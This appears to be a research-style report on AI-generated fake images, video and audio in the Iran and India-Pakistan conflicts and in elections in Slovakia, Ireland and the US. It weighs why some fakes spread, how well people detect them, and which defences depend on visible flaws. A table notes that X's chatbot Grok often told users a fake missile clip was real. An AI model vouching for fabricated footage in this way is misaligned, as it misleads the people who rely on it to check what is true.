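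The flaws in these pictures were visible without advanced forensics. In a street scene that supposedly showed a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car was in no known script. In another picture, a gunman had two different feet. The pictures got through because each buyer assumed that the supplier had checked them. German law recognises an "agency privilege", which generally lets a news outlet rely on material from an established agency. Deutsche Welle receives about 140,000 agency images a day. Some of the suspect pictures were older than the war. One purported to show a protest in November 2022, so the supply chain may have carried fakes for more than three years.

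After journalists became suspicious in March, news organisations used the same chain to withdraw or correct the pictures. ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs because it suspected AI had been used on some of them. Other agencies blocked SalamPix or sent out "kill notices", which tell clients to stop using a picture. RTL and Deutsche Welle published corrections. Social media has no equivalent way to contact everyone who has republished a fake.

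By the autumn, many of the fakes in circulation were old. On 8 September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) examined a clip that had been online since at least March. In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a compilation of supposed American strikes that mixed fake material with real footage from Lebanon and Gaza. Another AI clip of an attack on a carrier resurfaced on 3 November with that day's date attached, although fact-checkers had already debunked an earlier claim based on it (Lead Stories, *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, President Trump posted an AI-generated video of American troops kneeling in prayer on a runway. Willis's *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (2026) reports that the video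 had been on TikTok since April and that Lead Stories had identified it as AI-made that month.

### Six conditions, and the cases that do not fit

The record overrepresents fakes that somebody noticed, so a trait these cases share may be just as common among fakes that hardly anyone saw. Fakes that had the trait but spread poorly, or spread well without it, can help show whether it matters.

The most-viewed fakes show scenes without a speaker who could deny them, such as the ruined stadium and the missiles over Tel Aviv. Chaudhry is a counterexample. He was a named officer who appeared in front of cameras that day, and newspapers still published the false admission. His case suggests that being able to deny a fake helps little unless the audience can hear the denial and is inclined to believe it. Anyone in Rawalpindi could have refuted the stadium fake with a photograph. But a general has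 a press office to answer for him, while a fake of a building may go unanswered until somebody with a following takes an interest.

In India, wartime fakes plainly spread partly because their audience wanted them to be true. The Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers on X, urged people to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". When fact-checkers objected, some users defended the falsehoods as information warfare. Corrections have little effect on people who share a story they already suspect is false.

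But an enthusiastic audience is not enough to make a fake spread. Pakistanis presumably wanted an Indian admission of defeat as much as Indians wanted a Pakistani one, yet a fake in which India's army chief conceded the loss of four Rafale jets got only 59,600 views on the post that Dawn checked. Another fake, which put Indian losses at six jets and 250 soldiers, got 140,700 views, according to Dawn. In both clips the speaker looks back on the fighting, so they probably appeared after it, when fewer people were searching for news. A fake can also spread without a hopeful audience. The Burj Khalifa video circulated while residents and tourists in Dubai were worried about real drone and missile strikes, and many of them must have shared it out of fear.

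Factnameh saw something close to a natural test of whether a shortage of real footage helps fakes spread. When Israel bombed Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh's fact-checkers expected the usual old pictures with new captions. They found none, because residents had filled social media with their own graphic footage. Within a day, though, AI-made scenes of destruction in Israel were widespread. Real footage of one city evidently did not prevent fakes about another.

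Fakes can also spread when real footage of the same place is available. On the opening day of the 2026 war, Iran struck the base of the American Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and BBC Verify authenticated several videos of the attack. The following day, a fabricated satellite image from the *Tehran Times* began to circulate, showing much heavier damage. It seems to be based on a genuine picture taken in February 2025, since three parked vehicles are in the same positions in both. The real videos proved that Iran had hit the base, which if anything made the fake more believable. Commercial satellite images normally give people an independent view of the damage, but these were restricted. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and its competitor Vantor withheld pictures of American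 and allied bases.

The shortage of footage sometimes lasts only minutes. One picture captioned as an Iranian missile launch against Israel drew 4.5 million views after its author posted it before anyone had confirmed a launch, according to EBU Spotlight's *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict*. The Evin Prison clip appeared similarly quickly. In Dubai, the shortage was partly due to the United Arab Emirates' strict rules on what people may publish. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* mentions well-known Germans there who deleted material because they weren't sure it was allowed. So the condition holds fairly well, provided it means a shortage of footage that could settle the particular claim when people want to know.

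X's head of product said in March 2026 that 99% of the accounts spreading AI-made war videos were trying to earn money from its revenue-sharing scheme. X does not publish how many accounts it pays or how much, but Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimates the rate at 8 to 12 dollars per million views by verified users. If he is right, the image of missiles over Tel Aviv, which had 27 million views, would have earned at most about 325 dollars, and only if every viewer was verified. Creators also need five million views in three months to qualify. The scheme therefore pays more for a steady stream of fakes than for a single popular one, which fits the behavior of the accounts that grew fastest. One of them, Daily Iran Military, doubled its following on X to 1.4 million in six days of June 2025 while repeatedly posting falsehoods.

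Payment explains why people make fakes better than it explains why fakes spread. The page behind the Haifa clip could earn money through Meta's Stars program, but so could many pages whose posts reached few people. The Indian influencers who cheered on false reports said they were motivated by patriotism. Some may also have been paid, but they would probably have posted anyway.

**Amplification by states or broadcasters.** Official or professional endorsement clearly mattered for the Chaudhry video. It mattered even more for the false story about Karachi's port, which at least ten Indian news channels reported based on social media posts. Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, thinks the channels had little official information and were under pressure from an enormous audience. The stadium image, however, reached 9.6 million views from one user's post, and Khan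 and colleagues do not report that any broadcaster used it. A political endorsement can also have little effect. A former Pakistani provincial minister shared the clip about six jets and 250 soldiers, but the post that *Dawn* checked drew only 140,700 views.

It is also hard to tell whether the broadcast or the popularity came first. Broadcasters tend to pick up material that is already popular, so some of the fakes they carried would have spread widely without them. But broadcasters also reach people who are not on X and give viewers a reason to believe the claim. About half of Indian internet users get news from television, and the share of the whole population is probably higher because the survey underrepresents older and rural people.

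Large numbers of fakes can overwhelm the people who check them. The Haifa clip, which sat unread in a fact-checking queue, is direct evidence of this. Dealing with one copy also leaves the others in place, as with the Pokrovsk clips. But fakes don't have to be numerous to spread widely. Three videos accounted for the 100 million views the BBC reported in June 2025, and most of the stadium picture's reach came from a single post.

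AI fakes lengthened the checkers' queue, but it would have been long without them. In an analysis of Community Notes for Brookings, around one note in twelve mentioned AI during the early weeks of the 2026 war. That was a record, up from 1.5% around the 2024 American election. Some of these notes were probably wrong, since users also dismiss real footage as fake.

Of the six factors, a shortage of footage that could settle the claim has the best support. Factnameh saw that recycled fakes about Tehran did not appear when real footage was plentiful, but this is one observation by one organisation. The cases also differ in what happened after someone recognised the fake.

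| Fake | Reported reach | Could a named person deny it? | Who is known to have spread it | What stopped it, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry "admission", May 2025 | About 1.2 million views on two X posts; television and WhatsApp uncounted | Yes | Indian newspapers, a television channel, verified X users | News outlets deleted or rewrote their stories; no note on either X post |
| Ruined Rawalpindi stadium, May 2025 | 9.6 million views on one post | No | X users, with copies elsewhere | No note |
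| "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", June 2025 | No count reported | No | *Tehran Times* | Debunk and note; the post stayed up |
| Haifa clip, June 2025 | More than 700,000 views on one post | No | A Facebook page posing as a news source | Nine user reports had no effect; Meta removed the page after the Oversight Board's questions |
| Missiles hitting Tel Aviv, March 2026 | More than 300 posts, with tens of thousands of shares | No | Social media users | X's chatbot, Grok, often told users it was real |
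| SalamPix photographs, found in March 2026 | No count; at least seven news organisations | No | Photo agencies and their clients | Kill notices, deletions and published corrections |

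## What happened when deepfakes appeared just before an election?

People kept reposting fakes from the Iran war for months after fact-checkers had debunked them. But a fake meant to influence an election has to work before the polls close, so its maker has reason to release it late, when opponents have little time to answer. Fakers tried this in Slovakia in 2023, in New Hampshire in 2024 and in Ireland in 2025. The Irish and American fakes had no visible effect on the results, but people still argue about whether the Slovak one did.

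### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. The conversation never took place. Somebody had put clones of their voices over a still picture of them and added subtitles because the sound was so poor.

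Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread. According to its metadata, the file was created after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel from a private account called Gabika Ha, the earliest account traced. His post got about 13,000 views. Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the clip on his two personal Facebook accounts, where it got about 50,000 views. AFP's fact-checker Robert Barca estimated more than 100,000 views in total and another 30,000 on Instagram. These figures exclude the chain emails that also carried the clip.

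The response was faster than in most of the wartime cases. The police published a warning about AI-made recordings an hour after Marček's post. AFP began checking the clip at 3:45 p.m. and published its correction shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook flagged the video the same day. Slovakia's media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted copies. But the clip stayed on Telegram, and Marček's post was still on Facebook in November.

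This happened during the silence period, the two days before a Slovak election when the media may not discuss election news. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) think that the timing made the clip more powerful. The police and AFP still corrected it within hours, but the rule presumably kept the corrections off television, where people who never read fact-checks might have heard them. It may have kept the fake off television too. Indian newspapers and a broadcaster repeated General Chaudhry's false admission, but there are no reports of Slovak newsrooms making the same mistake.

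Harabin and Marček, both politicians with a following, gave the clip an audience that newsrooms did not, and neither had to vouch for it in detail. Robert Fico, Šimečka's main rival and the eventual winner, did not comment on it. De Nadal and Jančárik see a risk that a politician can share a deepfake as genuine and later claim to have believed it, a risk that gets less attention than the liar's dividend.

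The story also matched what many Slovaks already suspected. In a survey cited by Kőváry Sólymos, 54% of voters feared election fraud, and several parties had campaigned on the issue. On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the election for Progressive Slovakia. An official at the Slovak interior ministry saw similarities between the two stories but could not prove a connection. CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* describes another fake recording from the same week, in which Šimečka planned a steep rise in the price of beer. The backing of two politicians might explain why the first clip spread more than this one, but Šimečka's fame cannot, since both recordings imitated him.

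The claim that the fraud recording decided the election rests largely on exit polls that had Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that many of Fico's distrustful supporters would not talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. Pollsters also interview people for exit polls after they have voted, when the recording has already had any effect it will have on their choice, so the likely reason for a gap between the exit polls and the count is bad polling.

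De Nadal and Jančárik also give other reasons for Fico's victory. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Pro-Kremlin websites had been operating since at least 2010, and sympathy for Russia was recovering as people tired of the war in Ukraine. These conditions can explain the result without the recording. But they would also have made the recording easier to believe, and De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that it had no effect. Some people heard it on Telegram or through private messages, where nobody can measure the audience properly.

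### Ireland, October 2025

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate leading in the polls, had withdrawn. An imitation of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". Then an imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

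The video was live for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views when Facebook removed it, according to The Irish Times. People had shared it fewer than 200 times, though some outlets reported the 30,000 views as shares. The account had posted several other videos about the election. A copy remained on X after Facebook removed the original.

Accounts of the removal differ. The Irish Times reported that Meta acted on the Wednesday after the *Irish Independent* contacted it. The Electoral Commission, the independent body that runs Irish elections, told the Irish Examiner (*'Malicious deepfake'*) that it had learned of the video on Tuesday evening and immediately requested an urgent review through channels agreed in advance with the platforms. Both accounts could be true, in which case the video apparently stayed up overnight despite an official request. The Electoral Commission could not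 compel removal because its legal powers to do so had not come into force, owing to concerns raised by the European Commission.

Viewers had some reason to find the story plausible, because a third candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month. But his withdrawal didn't cancel the election, and his name stayed on the ballot. The imitation was also flawed, with unnatural mouth movements and a supporter's voice that had no visible speaker. On Wednesday, Connolly called the video a fabrication and said she would keep campaigning.

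Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes to Humphreys's 29%, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. A poll the week before had put her at 38% and Humphreys at 20%, with many undecided, so there is no sign that the fake hurt her. It would have been surprising if it had, because few voters could have seen it on Facebook. About 1.65 million people voted, based on the official figures for spoiled ballots. Even if every Facebook view had come from a different voter, fewer than one voter in fifty would have seen the video there. Connolly's lead was also so large that the case is weak evidence about how a fake might affect a close race.

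International IDEA describes a much wider set of falsehoods that included the RTÉ imitation. Posts linked Connolly to Hamas and Humphreys to the Orange Order, a Protestant organisation, and some used AI images of the two women. Others claimed that the election was rigged and urged people to spoil their ballots. Almost 13% of those who voted did so, an unprecedented share. Nobody can say how much of that was due to misleading posts, let alone to AI, since spoiling a ballot is also an ordinary way to protest against a short list of candidates. But if false material did affect this election, it more likely affected the number of spoiled ballots than Connolly's vote.

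### New Hampshire, January 2024

In January 2024, a recorded phone call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to wait until November to vote instead of voting in the state's primary. The advice was wrong, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. Up to 20,000 people received the call, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

Like the Zoom call with the fake Poroshenko, the robocall reached people privately, so no crowd could mock it. But nobody was on the line to explain away flaws in the recording, and people had to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the call's impact as limited, though nobody seems to have measured how many voters it kept at home.

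The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible for the calls, 6 million dollars. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for 1 million. The fine relied on rules against deceptive robocalls that had existed for years, so it did not require a new law about AI. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

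### Did deepfakes change results in 2024?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined the question more broadly in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title is a little misleading, because the 78 cases are all the uses of AI that Wired recorded in the 2024 elections. They include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers and a candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. Thirty-nine of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and four others were financial scams that used politicians' faces. That leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year when about half the world's population could vote.

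For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of producing something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech or misleading cuts, appeared seven times as often as AI material in the American election. They conclude that demand matters more than supply, because people accept false stories that suit their side, and a new fake mostly competes for the attention of partisans who already have plenty of them.

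The count of 78 is the weakest evidence here because it depends on what journalists noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. The cost estimates are more convincing, but they cover only single fakes, not campaigns that make dozens of versions, like the one behind the Pokrovsk clips.

In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), the misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that it is hard to change anyone's vote by any means. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effect was tiny. An AI fake also has to reach voters among everything else that competes for their attention, and then change what they do. Simon and Altay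 think better picture quality helps with neither, because people judge a video mostly by who shares it.

De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that studies showing low exposure to misinformation apply to a country like Slovakia, where trust in the news is very low and much of the traffic is on messaging apps. They add that a small group of believers can have a large political influence. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* points out that social media companies have increasingly cut off researchers' access to data, so the lack of evidence of harm may partly reflect a lack of data.

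Daepp and colleagues accept that deceptive deepfakes were scarcer than expected but dispute the usual explanation. They interviewed people who make political AI content and conclude that these creators often avoided hidden, hostile fakes because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If they are right, deceptive deepfakes were scarce in 2024 partly because creators chose to hold back, and they could stop doing so.

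The advertising experiments are also better evidence about some fakes than others. An ad tries to change which candidate voters prefer, which is difficult, while the Irish video only had to make them believe a piece of news. Simon and Altay note that people quickly change their beliefs in response to news from sources they trust, such as reports of Queen Elizabeth II's death. They think AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy, but whoever made the Irish video tried to use RTÉ's reputation by copying its newsreader. Their argument is therefore least reassuring about fakes that imitate a trusted broadcaster to report falsely that a candidate has quit or that voting has moved. They also allow that AI content could have more influence where little other information is circulating, and a silence period may create similar conditions.

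### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, most of them pro-Republican (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By October it had counted 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The project's totals overstate spending on deception because they include ads that used AI only to improve an image. The project also considers its totals almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to spot.

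The jump gives Daepp and colleagues some support. The American Prospect reports that campaign operatives in 2024 feared a public backlash if they used AI. Two years later, many evidently no longer did. But the tools had also improved a great deal, so a loss of restraint is not the only possible explanation.

Some of the ads were deepfakes in the strict sense. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) called it hyper-real. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets.

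Talarico won. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Earlier in the year, The Express Tribune had quoted strategists who thought AI videos could be persuasive. The results make it hard to argue that deepfakes were decisive, at least for the party that gained most from the spending, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and Republican ads elsewhere might have narrowed the party's losses.

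Most campaign ads ran for weeks, which gave their targets time to reply. Two videos in late October were closer to the Slovak case. One was a false newscast about Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, that used pictures of a former intern and attributed a made-up allegation to her. The other showed a supposed former student of Talarico's confessing to the camera. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University traced both to accounts that had earlier shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian network. Hany Farid thought AI had probably generated or altered both videos, though he called the Brown one fairly low-tech. X removed the first posts and suspended the users. A week before the election, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, which suggests a small audience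 for a Senate race.

### How elections differ from wars

The fixed date of an election helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can release a fake too late for a reply, when even a few hours' delay in taking it down may matter a great deal. But defenders can prepare for the same date. The Irish Electoral Commission had contacts at the platforms before the last week of the campaign, whereas the people who tried to report the Haifa clip had to rely on Meta's ordinary queue. A fake about how or when to vote also becomes useless once the polls close, but claims of a stolen election can become more useful to the losing side afterwards. In Slovakia that danger passed, partly because the man whom the recording portrayed as the victim won, and all the main parties accepted the result.

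An election may also have an authority that most voters accept as neutral. The Irish Commission had no candidate and knew whether the vote was going ahead, whereas Ukraine was a party to the war when it denied that its soldiers were surrendering at Pokrovsk. But such an authority can settle only a narrow range of questions. No electoral commission could have known whether Šimečka had a private conversation with a journalist, so the Slovak denials had to come from the two people accused and from state bodies that many Slovaks distrusted.

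An authority also has to be willing to speak. In earlier elections, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly identified some videos as Russian disinformation, but in October 2026 it did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the videos of Brown and Talarico. People who wanted an independent judgement had to get it from university researchers through the press.

The last difference is that police and courts can sometimes pursue the maker of an election fake, which is rarely possible when the maker works for an enemy state. About half of American states have passed laws on campaign deepfakes, many of which only require disclosure. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to make and distribute a deceptive deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result, with up to a year in jail, according to KEYT. One of the fake Talarico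 ads ran months before the November vote, outside that window. A federal court struck down a broader California ban from 2024 for violating the right to free speech. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* adds that most state laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they deter people.

They can deter only people whom investigators can find. Kramer was an American consultant who had used an American phone company. In Slovakia, the police first decided that the recording was not persuasive enough to justify a criminal case. After a prosecutor made them look again, they questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was. They never interviewed Harabin or asked experts to analyse the file's metadata, and they gave up in October 2024 because they could not identify the maker. Tódová complained, and the prosecutor ordered a third investigation.

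## Do more realistic fakes spread further?

The Slovak recording of Šimečka sounded so poor that somebody added subtitles, and some of the Pokrovsk clips still carried the Sora logo. Both still found an audience, which counts against the common assumption that more realistic fakes spread further. Generators have improved greatly since 2022, and people now struggle to recognise their output. But these incidents suggest that the improvement has mattered mainly because it made fakes cheap to produce and plentiful.

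### How well people recognise fakes

In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, a CNN report from March 2026, Dale recalls that social media filled with crude photo edits and mislabelled clips after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By 2026, people could use an AI tool to generate a video of a particular attack. Google's Veo 3 also adds background noise and lip-synced speech.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and on average got 62.5% right. Guessing would give 50%. To separate skill from mere suspicion, the team also calculated a measure called d′:

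d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Each viewer's ability to tell AI clips from real ones is scored as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of AI clips the viewer calls AI, F is the share of real clips the viewer calls AI, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Calling every clip AI doesn't raise the score, because H and F rise together. Guessing scores zero, and the average viewer scored 0.66, which is low. Overconfident viewers were more willing to share the clips with friends or family, though this is only a correlation.

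How a clip is made affects how often viewers recognise it as AI. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips. Viewers recognised 79% of the AI clips that animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

Liang, Ma and colleagues ran the test closest to wartime conditions in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators produce what came next. A propagandist could do the same with a genuine photograph of a city. Twenty reviewers recognised 60% of the AI clips and 72% of the real ones. They caught 69% of the clips from open-source generators, 53% of those from closed commercial ones and only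 41% of those from one commercial product, Seedance 2.0. The same people judged every generator's version of the same scenes, so this is better evidence that improvement makes fakes harder to spot than a comparison between studies from different years. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on still images in which detection rates also fell substantially for more advanced models.

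Small changes to real footage are also hard to see. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people labelled 20 clips each and got 75% right, but they had more trouble with subtle insertions than with obvious changes of style. The Russian flag-raising videos use this kind of insertion, putting invented soldiers into real landscapes.

People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated still images varies so much that an average means little. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which used generators from July 2025, 1,664 people got 85% right. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users got only 54% right. The gap is probably largely due to the choice of pictures, since Pavão deliberately picked difficult ones. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI images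 overall, but between 32% and 99% for individual images. Viewing conditions also matter. Kim and Kim's participants did almost four percentage points worse on phones than on computers, and on phones accuracy fell by about six points for every ten years of age. People in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) did worse once the images had been sent over the internet, as nearly all war images have.

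Cloned voices may be even harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They were right about 60% of the time when asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance. But in *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people 41% of the time. Ukrainians who had heard Zelensky every night for weeks would presumably have been harder to fool than these listeners.

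Participants in all these tests are told to look for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a feed, so real viewers might do worse. But the tests also leave out the caption, the account name and the replies, which can expose a fake that looks perfect. The rates therefore measure how well people judge a file, and are a much weaker guide to how many viewers would believe a post.

### Advice that expires

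Farid told Dale that tips from only months earlier on spotting AI fakes were no longer useful. Counting fingers used to help, but current generators rarely get hands wrong. That same month, Tuquero still recommended looking for unreadable shop signs, inconsistent lighting and clips of eight seconds or less, the maximum length for Veo. Clip length would stop being a useful clue as soon as Google raised that limit.

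Research can take even longer to catch up. In March 2026, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, in *Is Seeing Believing?*, recommended teaching people to notice odd shading, seams around the face, and lips that do not match the words, but their experiments used deepfakes from 2023. They also warn that a video without visible flaws is not necessarily authentic. That warning should last, because someone who has learned only to count fingers may take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

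More realistic fakes still contain flaws. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) examined a supposed photograph of the burial of children killed at the school in Minab. Framed portraits on two of the bodies showed the same girl, but viewers had to study the picture to notice, and few people do that before reacting to such an image.

### Crude material that spread anyway

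Some of the most popular fakes of the Iran war came from video games. One clip from War Thunder, a military game, supposedly showed an American warship shooting down an Iranian jet. PCGamesN's *Viral Iran conflict footage is actually just gameplay from War Thunder* found a post of it with 7.3 million views, although both the ship and the plane looked very dated. Texas governor Greg Abbott shared the clip with the words "Bye bye" and later deleted his post, according to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media*. Another game clip, of a supposed Iranian missile attack on an American fighter jet, reached 70 million views, according to a BBC count cited in IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos*, more than twice as many as the 2025 AI image of missiles over Tel Aviv.

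People can even present the same clip as footage of two different wars by changing only the caption. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Fighter Jets Involved In Real Dogfight*, traced a supposed air battle over Iran to a game clip that had circulated since May 2025, when people presented it as a battle between India and Pakistan.

Modern games look quite realistic, so the success of game footage does not show that crude fakes do well. But recycled footage poses another problem for the assumption. It is perfectly realistic, because it is real, and it has always been free, so fakers who wanted only realism would have had little need of AI. A generator also lets them show an event that no archive contains, such as the collapse of the Burj Khalifa.

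Some AI fakes spread despite obvious errors. BBC Verify described a June 2025 image of a downed Israeli jet surrounded by people as large as the nearby vehicles. EBU Spotlight reported a TikTok video of supposed strike damage in Iran, with hundreds of thousands of views, in which motionless firefighters vanished. Atkinson described a clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv whose maker had published the AI prompt in the caption, along with a notice that the video was for entertainment. Facebook users reposted the clip without the notice, and one claimed it was verified.

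Other popular AI material was never meant to look real. Iranian embassies posted Lego soldiers to mock the American campaign, according to infoepi's *CogDef Brief* (2026). The Soufan Center reported in *Iran's Use of Information Warfare* (2026) that propaganda videos by a producer called Explosive Media, some with rap soundtracks, went viral on Instagram and TikTok. Better graphics would hardly have helped, since people enjoyed this material for its humor.

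The one large dataset on this question also gives no sign that more realistic fakes spread further. Among the misleading X posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, those rated moderately or highly believable drew fewer likes and views than those rated low, after adjustment for other factors. This does not establish that realism makes fakes spread less, because the ratings cover the caption as well as the picture, the data end in January 2025, and the dataset, like the record of incidents, leaves out fakes that nobody recognised.

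### Deepfakes against text and audio

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people the same false claim in different forms. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers at University College Cork asked a first-year student to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They then compared the videos' effects on 443 participants with those of synthetic audio and plain text. The deepfakes created false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than text, which suggests that the claim itself accounted for much of the effect, though a professional deepfake might have been more effective.

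Wegmann and colleagues tested the effect of visible flaws. In their third experiment, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses, either the original or a version in which AI had replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. With both replaced, 54% of viewers said somebody had altered the video, compared with 14% for the original. Yet its credibility rating fell only from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale, and viewers learned just as much. The lesson was accurate and uncontroversial, so the same flaws might reduce the credibility of a false claim about a war more.

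Neither experiment measured sharing. Video may have an advantage there unrelated to persuasion, because users can scroll past text that participants in an experiment have to read. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, misleading posts with a video got 46% more reposts than those without any media, after adjustment.

### Harder to spot, cheaper, or open to anyone?

Better generators could help fakers by making each fake harder to spot, by making fakes cheap enough to produce in much larger numbers, or by letting people without skill or money make them. The incidents best support the second of these.

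The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network includes dozens of fact-checking organisations, counts how many of the network's fact-checks involve AI content. The share was 12% in October 2025, a record at the time (EDMO, 2025), and 16% in December, or 252 of 1,605 fact-checks (EDMO, 2026). It fell in April 2026, which EDMO thought might reflect a lack of big events and the closure of OpenAI's Sora app. By June it was back at 15%, probably because AI videos of football fans had become popular, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). Realism cannot explain the April dip, because generators did not become less realistic that month. Fewer big events and reduced access to AI tools can explain it, although fact-checkers may also have changed what they chose to check.

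Timothy Graham told the BBC that work that once needed professional video production now takes minutes (Copeland, in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge*). Low cost matters most to people who make fakes in bulk, because if X pays as little per view as Graham estimates, they can profit only if each attempt costs almost nothing.

The evidence that more people now make fakes is weaker. Drolsbach and colleagues found that accounts posting misleading AI content were newer and had fewer followers on average than accounts posting other misleading content (about 596,000 against 882,000). This is consistent with more people making fakes, but the person who posts a fake often did not make it.

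A fake probably only has to look real enough to pass a quick glance at a phone, and the game clips suggest that this does not take much realism. Beyond that point, extra realism matters most when a faker needs to convince one careful person, such as a picture editor or an officer receiving orders by telephone. Cheap production also helps fakers reach a higher standard, because they can make many clips and use only the most convincing. Of the 16,038 AI clips that Liang and colleagues put to reviewers, 633, or about one in 25, fooled all five people who judged them.

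None of this explains why one fake spreads further than another on the same day. A shortage of footage that could settle the claim is still a better explanation than picture quality.

### Which defences need fakes to have flaws

Even if realism has done little to help fakes spread, it threatens any defence that relies on finding mistakes. Most of the five defences rely only partly on them.

| Defence | Parts that rely on flaws | Parts that do not |
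|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | Lessons on hands, lighting or garbled text | Warnings about a particular claim, source or trick |
| Official channels | Pointing out errors in the fake | A denial, or fresh footage of the person or place |
| Detectors | Estimates based on traces that generation leaves in the file | None |
| Provenance standards | None | Signed records of a file's origin and edits |
| Platform action | Labels and removals that begin with a detector or an observant user | Blocking copies of known fakes; action against accounts that misrepresent who runs them |

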